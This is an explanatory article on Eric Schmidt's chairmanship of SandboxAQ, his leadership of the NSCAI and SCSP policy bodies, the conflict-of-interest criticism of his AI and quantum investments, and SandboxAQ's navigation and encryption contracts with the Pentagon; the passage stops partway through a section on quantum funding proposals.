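# Eric Schmidt's chairmanship of SandboxAQ and his role in US national-security technology policy

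## Eric Schmidt, SandboxAQ and the two policy bodies he led

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive and investor who ran Google from 2001 to 2011. Since March 2022 he has chaired SandboxAQ, a company in Palo Alto, California, that sells artificial intelligence and quantum-related technology to businesses and to the US government, including the military. He has also led two bodies that advise on technology and national security. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal commission that Congress created in 2018. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a private nonprofit that Schmidt founded in October 2021 to continue the commission's work. Both urged Washington to spend more on new technology to stay ahead of China.

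Someone who chairs a government supplier and also leads bodies that advise on what the government should fund may know the field better than officials do because he invests in it. That knowledge is much of the reason for asking such people to advise. He may also profit from his own advice, since higher federal spending on a technology tends to raise the value of the companies that sell it. Winters (2022) made this second point in *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, arguing that Schmidt and others like him guide federal AI policy while benefiting from it directly. Both can be true of the same recommendation. Overlapping roles create a motive, but they don't show that a disinterested adviser would have recommended anything different. Judging that requires knowing the dates, the money involved and the rules for each post.

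### The order of the roles

Most of the dates below come from a profile on the website of his science philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences' *Eric Schmidt*.

| Period | Body | Kind of body | Schmidt's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2011 | Google | Company | Chief executive and chairman |
| 2011–2015 | Google | Company | Chairman |
| 2015–2018 | Alphabet, Google's parent | Company | Executive chairman |
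| 2016–2020 | Defense Innovation Board | Pentagon advisory board | Chair |
| 2018–2020 | Alphabet | Company | Technical adviser |
| 2018–October 2021 | NSCAI | Federal commission | Chair |
| October 2021 onward | SCSP | Private nonprofit | Founder, chair and major funder |
| March 2022 onward | SandboxAQ | Company | Chairman and investor |

NSCAI closed about five months before SandboxAQ became an independent company, so Schmidt never chaired both at once. But his roles at SCSP and SandboxAQ have overlapped since the company's launch. SandboxAQ still listed him as chairman in June 2026, more than four years after the launch.

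Schmidt's work on NSCAI and his ties to SandboxAQ were less separate than the five-month gap suggests. The team that became SandboxAQ had worked inside Alphabet since 2016, when Schmidt was Alphabet's executive chairman, and he still advised Alphabet during NSCAI's first two years. These dates don't show that he dealt with the team in that period. He must have agreed to invest before the launch, but the launch date doesn't show when.

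Schmidt has also held an official post while chairing SandboxAQ. Congress later created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, and the Schmidt Sciences profile that gives his position at SandboxAQ also lists him as a commissioner. The commission's field is related to SandboxAQ's business because the company sells software to drug developers.

### How SandboxAQ began

Jack Hidary, an entrepreneur and quantum computing researcher, started the group at Alphabet in 2016. Alphabet spun it out on March 22, 2022, with Hidary as chief executive. "AQ" stands for AI and quantum. In its launch announcement, SandboxAQ (2022) said it had a staff of 55 engineers, scientists and technologists, and that its first customers included Vodafone Business, SoftBank Mobile and the Mount Sinai hospital network. It also named Schmidt as an investor and the new chairman of the board. The company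 makes software and does not try to build quantum computers. According to Silicon Republic's *Alphabet spins out quantum tech start-up SandboxAQ* (2022), the software ran on ordinary machines, and the company's early focus was security tools that would remain secure once quantum computers could break today's encryption.

SandboxAQ targeted government customers from the start, along with telecoms, finance and healthcare. Its advisory board included a former director of the National Security Agency, a former chief of naval operations, a former second-in-command of US national intelligence, and Ashton Carter, the former defense secretary who had asked Schmidt to serve on the Defense Innovation Board in 2016. These connections are documented, and they are common in defense technology. They are evidence of which customers SandboxAQ hoped to win, but not of how it won any particular contract.

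The company now has three main business lines, each under its own general manager, and a newer product for managing AI agents:

- The cybersecurity business helps clients find where they use encryption, and of which kind, and replace weak methods with post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and digital signatures that can resist attack by quantum computers.
- The AI simulation business predicts how molecules and materials will behave, using what the company calls large quantitative models, which it trains on scientific data and simulations instead of ordinary text.
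- The navigation business works on finding a position without GPS by matching measurements of the Earth's magnetic field to a map.
- Switch AI, which SandboxAQ (2026) expanded in October, gives companies control over the AI agents that their staff use.

### Investors and valuation

Alphabet kept no shares at the spin-out. SandboxAQ raised its money from outside investors, in a first round that Silicon Republic, citing Reuters, put at nine figures. The investors included Schmidt, Breyer Capital, Guggenheim Investments, funds advised by T. Rowe Price, and the venture firm of Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce.

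In December 2024 the company raised more than $300 million in a much larger round, at a valuation of $5.3 billion before the new money, according to Verdict. The investors included Mumtalakat, Bahrain's sovereign wealth fund. In April 2025 the company raised another $150 million from new backers including Nvidia, BNP Paribas and Google, whose parent had spun off SandboxAQ three years earlier. That brought the round to $450 million and the company's valuation to $5.75 billion, as reported in The Star's *AI startup SandboxAQ adds Nvidia, Google as backers, raises additional $150 million* (2025). The later valuation equals the earlier $5.3 billion plus the $450 million raised, so it includes the investors' cash. SandboxAQ (2025) said it had by then raised over $950 million in total. It also named as an investor IQT (formerly In-Q-Tel), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence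 agencies.

The $5.75 billion valuation was still the figure in use in June 2026, when Stan (2026) reported the federal award in *SandboxAQ wins $500M US award to find chip materials*. It takes the price a few investors agreed to pay for new shares and applies it to the whole company, whose shares do not trade on a stock market. Through the award, the Commerce Department acquired a stake that NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ* describes as minority and non-controlling, so the government now owns part of its own supplier.

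### What the chairman controls, and what he owns

Running SandboxAQ, including its hiring, products and sales, is the job of its chief executive, Hidary, not its chairman. The board oversees him. In an ordinary American corporation, the directors appoint the chief executive, can dismiss him, and approve the largest decisions, such as issuing shares or selling the business. The chairman leads the board's meetings and shapes the agenda, but usually has one vote like any other director. He can have more power if he owns a large block of voting shares or if a shareholder agreement gives him special rights, but a private company need not publish such agreements.

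The title of chairman alone is not evidence that Schmidt negotiated a contract or worked on a bid. But directors have a legal duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, and a director who is also an investor gains personally when the company's value rises. This duty and financial interest matter more for a conflict of interest than who runs the business day to day, because Schmidt would gain from a policy that raised the company's value even if he never spoke to a procurement officer.

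How much Schmidt would gain is not public, so any argument based on the size of his stake relies on a guess. SandboxAQ named him as an investor in 2022 and again in 2025, each time without giving a sum or a percentage. Winters calls him a "substantial and founding investor" but gives no figure. At the 2025 valuation, each 1 percent of the company would be worth about $57 million on paper, before accounting for any special rights of different share classes.

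### A federal commission and a private one

Congress directed NSCAI to review advances in AI and related technologies and to advise Congress and the president. The commission was publicly funded and closed when its mandate ended. SCSP has no such mandate, and its founder chose its subject. According to its *What We Do*, SCSP extends the commission's work to technologies beyond AI and to concerns beyond national security. This wider scope includes more of the fields where SandboxAQ does business. No official has to receive SCSP's reports or respond to them, so its influence depends on its reputation, contacts and events such as its annual AI expo in Washington.

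The ethics rules differ more sharply. Outside experts on a federal commission usually serve as special government employees, part-time advisers who must obey some of the federal ethics laws. The most important of these is a criminal statute that forbids an official to take part in a "particular matter" affecting his own finances, which include the interests of a company he directs. Contracts and grants are particular matters, but broad policy that affects a large and varied group of people generally is not. Advice to spend more on AI research across the government comes close to being broad policy of this kind. The law can therefore permit a commissioner with large technology investments to recommend more spending on technology, so critics can object to a conflict of interest without alleging a crime.

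That statute does not apply to SCSP, because working there does not make someone a federal officeholder. Charity law applies instead, and it restricts dealings between a private foundation and its insiders, such as loans, sales and transfers of assets. These rules protect the charity's money from its founder, but they do not stop the charity from recommending a policy that would help a company the founder has invested in.

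Federal openness laws also covered NSCAI, although it resisted them at first. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public the right to request government records, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees to meet in public. EPIC sued, and a court ordered the commission to open its meetings and records. Winters worked for EPIC, so his view of the commission's attitude is a litigant's, but the court order is a matter of record. Even after the order, the government withheld from EPIC all of Schmidt's 38-page financial disclosure, which was far longer than those of his fellow commissioners.

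Neither law applies to SCSP, which can meet in private and keep its correspondence private. Many of its people had worked under both laws. According to SCSP's staff list, its chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, was NSCAI's executive director, its chief operating officer was the commission's chief of staff, and its legal director was the commission's general counsel. SCSP's chief of staff had kept NSCAI in compliance with the advisory committee law.

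### SCSP's place in the Schmidt foundations

Schmidt announced SCSP on October 5, 2021, as NSCAI was finishing. He modeled it on a study project that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 under Henry Kissinger, and Kissinger endorsed SCSP. Robert Work, who had led NSCAI alongside Schmidt, joined its board with two other former senior defense and security officials and a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. "Our government cannot be a passive actor, but it needs help," Schmidt said in SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges to Continue Its Work* (Miller, 2021) reported that month that Schmidt was putting his own money into SCSP.

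SCSP is legally a subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a private foundation of the Schmidt family. The Schmidt Family Foundation is a separate charity. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*, still described SCSP as a subsidiary of the Fund in June 2025 and called Schmidt SCSP's major funder. Schmidt chairs SCSP and is also the unpaid president of the Fund, which finances it.

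Because of this structure, public information about SCSP's finances comes from the Fund's tax returns. ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* lists the Fund's assets as $1.59 billion at the end of 2024. For 2022, the Fund listed Bajraktari among its officers with pay of $579,500, and five other SCSP staff earned between about $302,000 and $407,000. The Fund's totals cover all of its projects, so they can't be used to work out what SCSP costs. Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, a directory entry from May 2026, places SCSP under a "Schmidt Operating Foundation" and names the Fund only as the channel for SCSP's money. But the Fund's 2024 return still includes SCSP executives, and the older account of SCSP's ownership has better support.

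Tax law penalizes private foundations that lobby, but it exempts nonpartisan analysis, as well as advice that a congressional committee requests in writing. A policy institute can do a lot within those exemptions. In its *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), which covers 2021, the Fund answered "No" when asked whether it had tried to influence legislation. SCSP existed for only three months of that year.

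Before a House hearing, a private witness must disclose any position he holds as a director, officer or adviser of an organization with an interest in the subject. *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Schmidt, 2023), filed for his testimony on behalf of SCSP to the House committee on competition with China, lists SandboxAQ, the defense software company Rebellion Defense and several others. A witness must also report federal grants and contracts related to the hearing, but only his own and those of the body he represents. Schmidt reported none for himself or SCSP. He did not have to list SandboxAQ's government contracts because he was not representing the company, and the rule did not require him to state how much of it he owned.

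## The AI commission's case on China and the complaints about Schmidt's investments

NSCAI delivered its final report in March 2021. Its central claim was that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade unless Washington spent far more on the technology. Schmidt was urging this spending while holding investments in companies that might receive it, and much of the later criticism of him focused on that more than on the claim about China.

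### The argument of the final report

The commission reasoned from the fact that AI is useful to both civilians and soldiers. In *Joint Written Testimony* to two House subcommittees, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) argued that a machine that can perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person gives an advantage in any field, so countries and companies that master AI will gain power from it.

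In the report's opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" and a leader in some applications. The commissioners told Congress that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. They also warned that the armed forces could lose their technical edge within ten years if they did not adopt AI faster.

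The commission thought private industry would not solve this alone. The computing power and data needed for the most advanced work were growing so fast that only a few large companies and powerful states might be able to afford it. The government therefore had to pay for research and open it to more people. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* puts non-defense AI research at $2 billion in fiscal 2022 and doubles it every year, to $32 billion in 2026. Another $8 billion a year for defense research brings the 2026 total to $40 billion, which Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment."

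The commission's argument included chips because AI runs on them and the United States no longer made the most advanced ones. Most of those came from a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, and Schmidt and Work put the cost at perhaps $35 billion.

The report also called for closer partnership with American companies, the advice that most closely matched a technology investor's interests. The commission wanted the government to create markets for AI, and its smaller proposals included a $100 million Pentagon fund for buying commercial AI products. Schmidt and Work expected "hundreds of billions in federal spending" in the coming years.

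Other recommendations had little to do with anyone's investments. The commission proposed a White House technology council, an academy to train digital experts for government, and a public commitment that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

Winters objected that the commission wanted money for AI without binding limits on its use. The funding table gives that complaint some support, with requests of $1.2 million for independent testing of national-security AI that could affect people in the United States and $21.5 million for officials responsible for the proper use of AI in security agencies. But oversight rules can cost little to write, so the small sums don't prove that the commission thought oversight unimportant.

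### What it said about quantum computing

Quantum computing was one of eight technologies in which the commission wanted American leadership. The commission said the United States led in quantum research but warned that it could lose its edge in national-security uses, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Commission Urges US to Focus on National Security Quantum Apps* (2021). It recommended trusted suppliers of parts and materials, and work on hybrid algorithms, which divide a calculation between a quantum computer and an ordinary one. It also wanted the government to announce specific uses for quantum computers, to show private investors that a market existed.

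This part of the report is the closest to SandboxAQ's field. Winters quotes Schmidt describing the company's approach as a combination of "today's high-performance computing power and emerging quantum platforms," which resembles the hybrid methods the commission favored. But the commission recommended support for a whole field, and its funding table has no line for quantum computing, so the similarity is not evidence that Schmidt had the Alphabet team in mind.

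### What became law

The commission made its advice easy to enact by supplying draft legislation and executive orders and by releasing recommendations as it went along. By March 2021, Congress had adopted a number of these recommendations in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, according to NSCAI's *Final Report*. That September the commission said on Twitter that its work had inspired hundreds of bills, some of which were already law.

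The commission's largest success was in chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing, research and supply chains, well above the $35 billion the commission had proposed. The act also created a 25 percent tax credit for manufacturers' capital spending and authorized $10 billion for regional technology hubs; the commission had proposed a network of regional innovation clusters.

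Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, published by a technology watchdog in July 2023, traces Schmidt's part in the law:

- In 2019 Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, proposed $100 billion for advanced technology and said he had "received input" from Schmidt.
- The resulting bill, the Endless Frontier Act, died in committee in 2020. In April 2021 Schmidt and a group of former national security leaders urged President Biden to support it, and its sponsors reintroduced it a week later.
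- Senator Michael Bennet said that his amendments to the Senate's wider competition bill drew on NSCAI's recommendations.
- In July 2021 Schmidt told Nikkei Asia that the commission "played a big role" in getting that bill through the Senate.

The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) likewise found that the commission's report had heavily influenced the bill. None of this shows how much of the law would have passed without Schmidt. A chip shortage was already costing American carmakers billions of dollars, which gave Congress a separate reason to act. Schmidt also has reason to play up his influence so he can claim credit, as do his critics, who want to show what was at stake.

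Congress largely did not carry out the recommendation that critics cite most often, the $32 billion for AI research. The government put about $3.3 billion into non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. That was about a fifth of the $16 billion the commission had wanted for that year. Schmidt's own nonprofit, SCSP (2024), wrote that spending on AI research was far short of the $32 billion target and that the CHIPS and Science Act remained underfunded.

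### The companies in the complaints

The complaints about Schmidt's time on the commission concern companies other than SandboxAQ, which was then still a team inside Alphabet. Any Alphabet shares he held would have given him only a very small indirect interest in that team, because it had about 55 people when it left one of the world's largest companies. The shares would have mattered more as a stake in Google, a major AI developer and a bidder for defense work. Winters did list SandboxAQ among Schmidt's investments in April 2022, just after the spin-out. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter that December, the most formal of the complaints, does not mention SandboxAQ, although Schmidt had chaired the company for nine months by then.

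Warren (2022) wrote to the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, after two news investigations that October. CNBC had reported that Schmidt helped write AI laws without publicly disclosing his investments in AI startups. Protocol, a technology news site, had reported that he and his business partners put more than $2 billion into companies focused on AI. Warren's letter relays these findings about particular companies:

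| Company | Schmidt's link | What the reporting found |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion Defense | Investment by his venture firm, Innovation Endeavors | The Air Force selected it for up to $950 million in contracts on a battle management system |
| Duality Technologies | Investment by Innovation Endeavors | It won contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, while he chaired NSCAI |
| Beacon | Personal investment | It uses AI in products for freight shippers |

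The $950 million is the maximum Rebellion could receive, not a payment. The reporting establishes that Schmidt's firm invested in Rebellion and Duality and that the government awarded both companies work, but it does not show that he was involved in either selection.

PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, summarizing another outlet's report, gave a broader count of 57 or more AI companies. That figure covers investments by Schmidt's own venture funds and by funds in which he only has a stake, so it includes companies he may not have chosen himself. It is better evidence of his wide financial exposure to AI than of a conflict of interest in any one decision.

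Warren also raised Schmidt's earlier post on the Defense Innovation Board. ProPublica had reported in 2019 that Google won a $17 million Pentagon subcontract for image recognition software a year after his seat on the board let him see how the department used such services. Board members could reportedly travel anywhere and talk to anyone in the department, except about the most secret programs. The concern here is that inside knowledge can help a company even if its executive never gives self-interested advice.

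One of the commission's recommendations led fairly directly to a venture run by people close to Schmidt. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, has pointed out that the commission's final report proposed an investment consortium modeled on In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment fund that later backed SandboxAQ. In September 2021, a month before the commission closed, an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture, incorporated America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit that invests in technology. Its president was Gilman Louie, a former head of In-Q-Tel who served on the commission with Schmidt. A press release that the fund later removed listed Schmidt among its directors and main funders. The fund told the watchdog in 2023 that it had neither applied for nor received CHIPS and Science Act money.

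### The Chinese fund and the trip to Beijing

Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, from April 2024, found in tax filings that the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the foundation that now houses SCSP, put nearly $17 million into a feeder fund in 2019. The feeder fund pools investors' money and passes it to a larger fund run by Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI companies in its portfolio. NSCAI's final report later called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" when discussing China's challenge to democratic values in technology. The foundation still held more than $16 million in the feeder fund at its most recent filing.

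The Hillhouse investment is awkward for someone who was warning Congress about Chinese AI, but it fits poorly with the idea that Schmidt gave his advice to enrich himself. Policies that held back Chinese AI companies would tend to hurt the investment. The money also belonged to a charitable foundation, so any gain would have gone to the foundation, not to Schmidt personally.

The investigation also obtained emails about a trip Schmidt made to China in November 2019. A Schmidt Futures employee asked a research director at NSCAI to suggest AI-related meetings for Schmidt "in a personal capacity," and the director replied the same day that they would be "happy to help out." The employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page summary of interesting companies in Beijing. During the trip Schmidt dined with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now invests in Chinese AI.

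Schmidt was a special government employee, and the ethics rules bar such advisers from having subordinates do private work on official time. The emails come closer to showing a specific breach than anything in the reporting on his American investments. But the names of the people assigned to the tasks are blacked out in the released copies, which also don't include any recommendations from the commission's staff.

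### How far the ethics law reaches

Warren's letter relies mainly on the conflict-of-interest statute that binds special government employees, which applies only to an official who takes part "personally and substantially" in the matter at issue. A violation can bring up to five years in prison or a civil penalty, which Warren put at up to $110,107 per violation. The Pentagon also requires members of its own advisory boards to sign a statement disqualifying themselves from matters that affect their disclosed investments.

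Chairing a commission and signing its report would easily count as personal and substantial participation. It is less clear whether the report's advice was a "particular matter" or broad policy. Under federal ethics regulations, a particular matter must focus on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. The plan to raise AI research spending probably did not meet that test, because the money would have gone through many agencies to universities, laboratories and companies of many kinds.

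Advice about a single industry may or may not require an adviser with investments in it to step aside. The commission's chip proposals included $15 billion in factory grants, enough for about five projects at an average of $3 billion each. Few companies could build such a factory, so an adviser who owned shares in a likely recipient would have had more reason to step aside. The Tech Transparency Project found that the Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in several chip companies, including Micron and NXP. But it reported those holdings in 2023, so the finding does not show what the foundation owned when the commission was writing its report.

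The regulations also make an exception for advisory committee members who work in the industry under discussion, if the matter affects their employer only as one of a group. This helps explain how Andy Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle could sit on the commission. The exception covers interests that come from a job, not from owning shares, so it would not have covered Schmidt's venture investments.

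Warren wrote that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest" and that his investments and the lack of public disclosure "create the appearance" of profiteering. In *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022), her office said the contracts "may have created a direct financial conflict." She did not accuse him of a crime, but even the appearance of a conflict can damage trust in an adviser's recommendation.

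Her ten questions were mostly about what the Pentagon knew and did. She asked:

1. how it checks board members' investments for conflicts;
2. whether it had referred any concerns to ethics officials or its inspector general;
3. whether Schmidt had received waivers from the ethics rules;
4. whether other members of the two bodies had received them;
5. whether anyone had asked members to sell investments;
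6. whether it had received disclosures about Innovation Endeavors' stakes in current or prospective contractors;
7. whether it knew about Beacon, and if so whether it advised Schmidt to sell or step aside;
8. whether it had required any board member to withdraw from a matter or meeting;
9. whether it had received complaints beyond those of Roma Laster, a former board employee who had objected to Schmidt's closeness to the department;
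10. whether its 2021 review of advisory boards had changed anything.

She set a deadline of January 17, 2023. The questions on waivers and withdrawals matter most legally, because an official who obtains a valid waiver or stays out of a matter has not broken the statute.

### Schmidt's reply and the case for industry advisers

Schmidt's spokesperson told the Tech Transparency Project in 2023 that he "has fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements" and had volunteered his time under administrations of both parties. Warren's letter supports part of this, since she acknowledged that Schmidt had disclosed his Beacon investment to the government, although the public learned of its connection to his advisory work only later.

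Confidential disclosure lets ethics officials look for conflicts of interest, but it does not help a member of Congress or a reader decide how far to trust a recommendation. The spokesperson's statement also does not make clear whether Schmidt ever withdrew from a discussion because of an investment.

There is a good case for having people like Schmidt on such a commission. Its business members were frustrated by the government's slow adoption of AI because they had seen large organizations manage it, and in its report the commission named a shortage of technical talent as the government's greatest obstacle. Schmidt also could not write the recommendations alone. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, who reached consensus and published more than 700 pages of drafts for public comment. Consensus was a limited safeguard, though, because several commissioners came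 from companies that also stood to gain from higher spending.

Warren's proposed remedy, the Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, would make agencies publish advisory board members' ethics and recusal information, and would hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal staff. It would still allow industry figures to serve on the boards.

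## SandboxAQ's defense contracts and Schmidt's advice to Congress, 2022 to 2025

SandboxAQ began working for the US military in its first year as an independent company, with a 2022 study of the Air Force's encryption. In 2023 the Air Force hired it to work on navigation, and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, chose it to test new encryption. In December 2025 the company announced a five-year agreement with the Pentagon's chief information officer. The announcements of the last three deals give no prices.

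Over the same years, Schmidt advised Congress, usually as chair of SCSP. Some of his advice would have enlarged the markets for SandboxAQ's two main defense products, but much of it was unrelated to them.

### Navigating by the Earth's magnetic field

The navigation contract came through Small Business Innovation Research, a federal program that pays small companies to develop new technology. The program usually funds a feasibility study before development. SandboxAQ won a "Direct-to-Phase-II" contract, which lets companies skip the study if they have already done equivalent work.

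GPS receivers rely on faint radio signals from satellites, which an enemy can jam or fake. SandboxAQ's alternative, AQNav, uses the fact that rocks in the Earth's crust differ in how magnetic they are, so the magnetic field varies slightly from place to place. Magnetic navigation works in four steps:

1. Sensors on the aircraft measure the field repeatedly along the route.
2. Software removes the interference from the aircraft itself, whose metal body and wiring have magnetic fields of their own. SandboxAQ uses AI for this step.
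3. The software compares the cleaned readings with a magnetic map from earlier surveys. A single reading could match many places, but a long series of readings matches very few.
4. The best match gives the aircraft's position and corrects the errors that build up in its other instruments.

The method is hard to jam because it doesn't depend on a radio signal, but it needs an accurate map and works less well where the field barely changes. The sensors use quantum effects to detect tiny differences in the field, but the system doesn't need a quantum computer.

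SandboxAQ worked with units that fly the C-17, a large transport aircraft. In July 2023 it joined Mobility Guardian, an Indo-Pacific exercise and the largest in the history of the Air Force's Air Mobility Command. The command had invited the company to gather data in operational conditions, according to *Quantum navigation aims to overcome GPS limitations, transform operations* (Good, 2023), an article by an Air Force public affairs writer. Craig Fitzpatrick, SandboxAQ's director of federal programs, told Good that quantum navigation showed "great initial promise" but that no single system would replace GPS one for one.

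Good gives no figure for AQNav's accuracy. The exercise is evidence that the Air Force took the idea seriously, but not that a crew could rely on the system.

### Finding weak encryption

The company's other defense product addresses a threat that begins before anyone has built a powerful quantum computer. Much of today's encryption starts with a mathematical exchange in which two computers agree on a secret key. An eavesdropper can record the exchange and the message that follows now. An ordinary computer would take far too long to work out the key, but a large enough quantum computer could do it later.

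A spy agency can therefore copy encrypted data now and read it once such a machine exists. Switching to post-quantum cryptography later would protect new messages but not the copies already taken. If a weapon design must stay secret for 15 years and the machine arrives in ten, the agency could read a copy stolen today five years before the secrecy period ends.

DISA's agreement with SandboxAQ, announced in June 2023, was for a prototype of quantum-resistant public key infrastructure, the system of digital certificates that people and machines use to prove who they are. The agency chose the company from a pool of vendors after a three-phase process, according to the press release *Defense Agency Awards SandboxAQ Contract to Provide Quantum-Resistant Cryptography Solutions*, published by The Quantum Insider. Microsoft supplied the software platform as a subcontractor, and the consulting firm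 Deloitte helped with implementation. Hidary, SandboxAQ's chief executive, would not tell Reuters reporter Jane Lanhee Lee how much the deal was worth.

The deal was an other transaction agreement, a type of contract exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. If the Pentagon picks a prototype competitively and the prototype succeeds, the law allows the Pentagon to award a larger production deal without a new competition. A small first agreement can be worth much more to a company than its price. SandboxAQ's head of public sector business, Jen Sovada, spoke at the time of "follow-on deployments to wider architectures."

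The larger agreement came on December 10, 2025. SandboxAQ (2025) said that the Pentagon's chief information officer would use its AQtive Guard software to find and list the encryption across the department's systems, and that other defense agencies could also adopt it. The company said the work built on a demonstration for DISA, which it called successful, and the second agreement suggests that the department was satisfied too. SandboxAQ did not say whether the Pentagon had used the route that avoids a new competition.

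AQtive Guard first makes an inventory of an organization's cryptography. Large organizations often don't know everywhere they use encryption, because it is built into old software, cloud services and equipment from many suppliers. In an interview with S&P Global (2026), Andrew McLaughlin, SandboxAQ's chief operating officer, compared the inventory to listing every lock in a house and what each one protects. The inventory finds expired certificates, keys that are too short and outdated methods, many of which an ordinary hacker could exploit today. The software then ranks the weaknesses so that staff can fix the worst first. McLaughlin said that, "looking ahead," the product could also replace weak encryption automatically.

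He also said that skeptics expected quantum attacks between 2032 and 2035, and that Singapore had named 2029. Companies that sell protection benefit when customers believe the earlier dates. But the need for an inventory doesn't depend much on which date is right, since replacing encryption across an organization the size of the Pentagon takes years.

Washington's interest in post-quantum cryptography predated SandboxAQ's contracts. Congress passed a law in late 2022 to move federal agencies toward it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing the new standards. NIST chose SandboxAQ and Microsoft in 2022 to help work out how organizations could switch.

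### What Schmidt told Congress

Schmidt first appeared before Congress in this period on March 8, 2023, at a House subcommittee hearing on AI. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2023), he recommended that online platforms establish where content comes from, know who their users are and publish the algorithms that select what people see. None of this would have helped SandboxAQ, which does not run a platform or sell specifically to platform operators.

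Schmidt went further when answering members' questions. In the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Advances in AI* (2023), he called competition with China over AI a "national emergency" and added quantum technology to the fields the country had to win. He also criticized the military for buying software through 15-year procurement cycles and complicated bidding among a few contractors. Faster buying would help many young software companies, including SandboxAQ, whose DISA agreement three months later avoided many of the ordinary purchasing rules.

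Another witness at the hearing, Scott Crowder of IBM, had a similar commercial interest but stated it openly. He began by saying that he represented IBM's quantum business and that the company had developed technology for the switch to quantum-safe encryption. Members could therefore take that interest into account when he went on to call federal investment in quantum computing insufficient. Schmidt appeared as chair of a nonprofit, although he described himself as "associated with a number of" technology companies. When a member asked Crowder how quantum computers would affect encryption, Schmidt did not comment.

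Schmidt's testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on May 17, 2023, related more closely to SandboxAQ's business. He argued that the United States should stop sending home Chinese-born scientists it had trained. He said China's lead in quantum technology began with one such scientist, and that now "they're creating store now, decrypt later to decrypt all of our messages." The transcript is in the committee's *Leveling the Playing Field* (2023).

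SandboxAQ's encryption software is meant to counter that threat, and the company announced its DISA agreement the following month. But Schmidt was arguing about immigration and did not ask Congress to buy anything to deal with the threat, and DISA's three-phase selection was probably well advanced by then. The remark shows that he described to lawmakers a danger from which his company stood to earn money, but it does not show that he was trying to win the company the contract.

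That autumn Schmidt wrote a statement, *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, for the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of private meetings between senators and outside experts. He repeated NSCAI's call for $32 billion for non-defense AI research and praised the Pentagon for working more closely with start-ups. He said that the private sector's technology "should be available to our military." This would widen the market for a company like SandboxAQ, but the statement is mainly about drones, the war in Ukraine and the spread of powerful AI models, and does not discuss quantum technology or encryption.

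His testimony to the House energy committee in April 2025 had even less to do with the company. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt (2025) called for a larger electricity grid to supply AI data centers, a national push for fusion power and a White House council on technology competition. His one recommendation relevant to SandboxAQ was to spend much more on cybersecurity in the energy sector and set high mandatory standards. Power companies use encryption and could buy AQtive Guard. But Schmidt wrote about using AI to detect attacks, not about encryption, so any benefit to SandboxAQ would have been indirect.

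### The case for quantum funding

The advice that best matched SandboxAQ's products came from people who worked with Schmidt. In spring 2024, his chief of staff, Andrew Moore, and Johannes Lang, a scholar at the Harvard Kennedy School, published *The quantum revolution may be just around the corner* in The Hill. They urged Congress to renew the National Quantum Initiative, the main federal program for quantum research, by passing a stalled bill that they said would provide $3.6 billion.

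Moore and Lang argued that the government should help companies bring quantum technology to market, and that sensors were closer to practical use than computers. They wrote that quantum sensing could provide a backup to GPS and help the United States and its allies overcome the kind of electronic warfare Russia was using in Ukraine. SandboxAQ already had an Air Force contract to develop such a system. The article identifies Moore as chief of staff to "former Google CEO Eric Schmidt" but does not mention that he chaired SandboxAQ.

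Readers should have had that information, but the article is not evidence that Schmidt directed its argument. The bill's money was for research institutes and quantum-component foundries, not for buying navigation systems. The House Science Committee had approved the bill unanimously, so support for it extended well beyond people with a stake in quantum companies.

In 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) made a larger request. Its *Memos to the President Quantum Computing* recommended $1 billion a year for quantum sensing and communications from fiscal 2026 to 2029, and another $2 billion a year for research on the three most promising types of quantum computer. SCSP estimated that the US government had invested about $4 billion in quantum technology so far, roughly the four-year total proposed for sensing and communications alone, compared with $13 billion to $15 billion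 of public investment in China.

SandboxAQ's potential gain varies by proposal:

- **Sensing:** This is the closest match, because AQNav uses quantum sensors. SCSP itself noted that sensors, unlike most quantum technology, did not need further breakthroughs to become commercial products.
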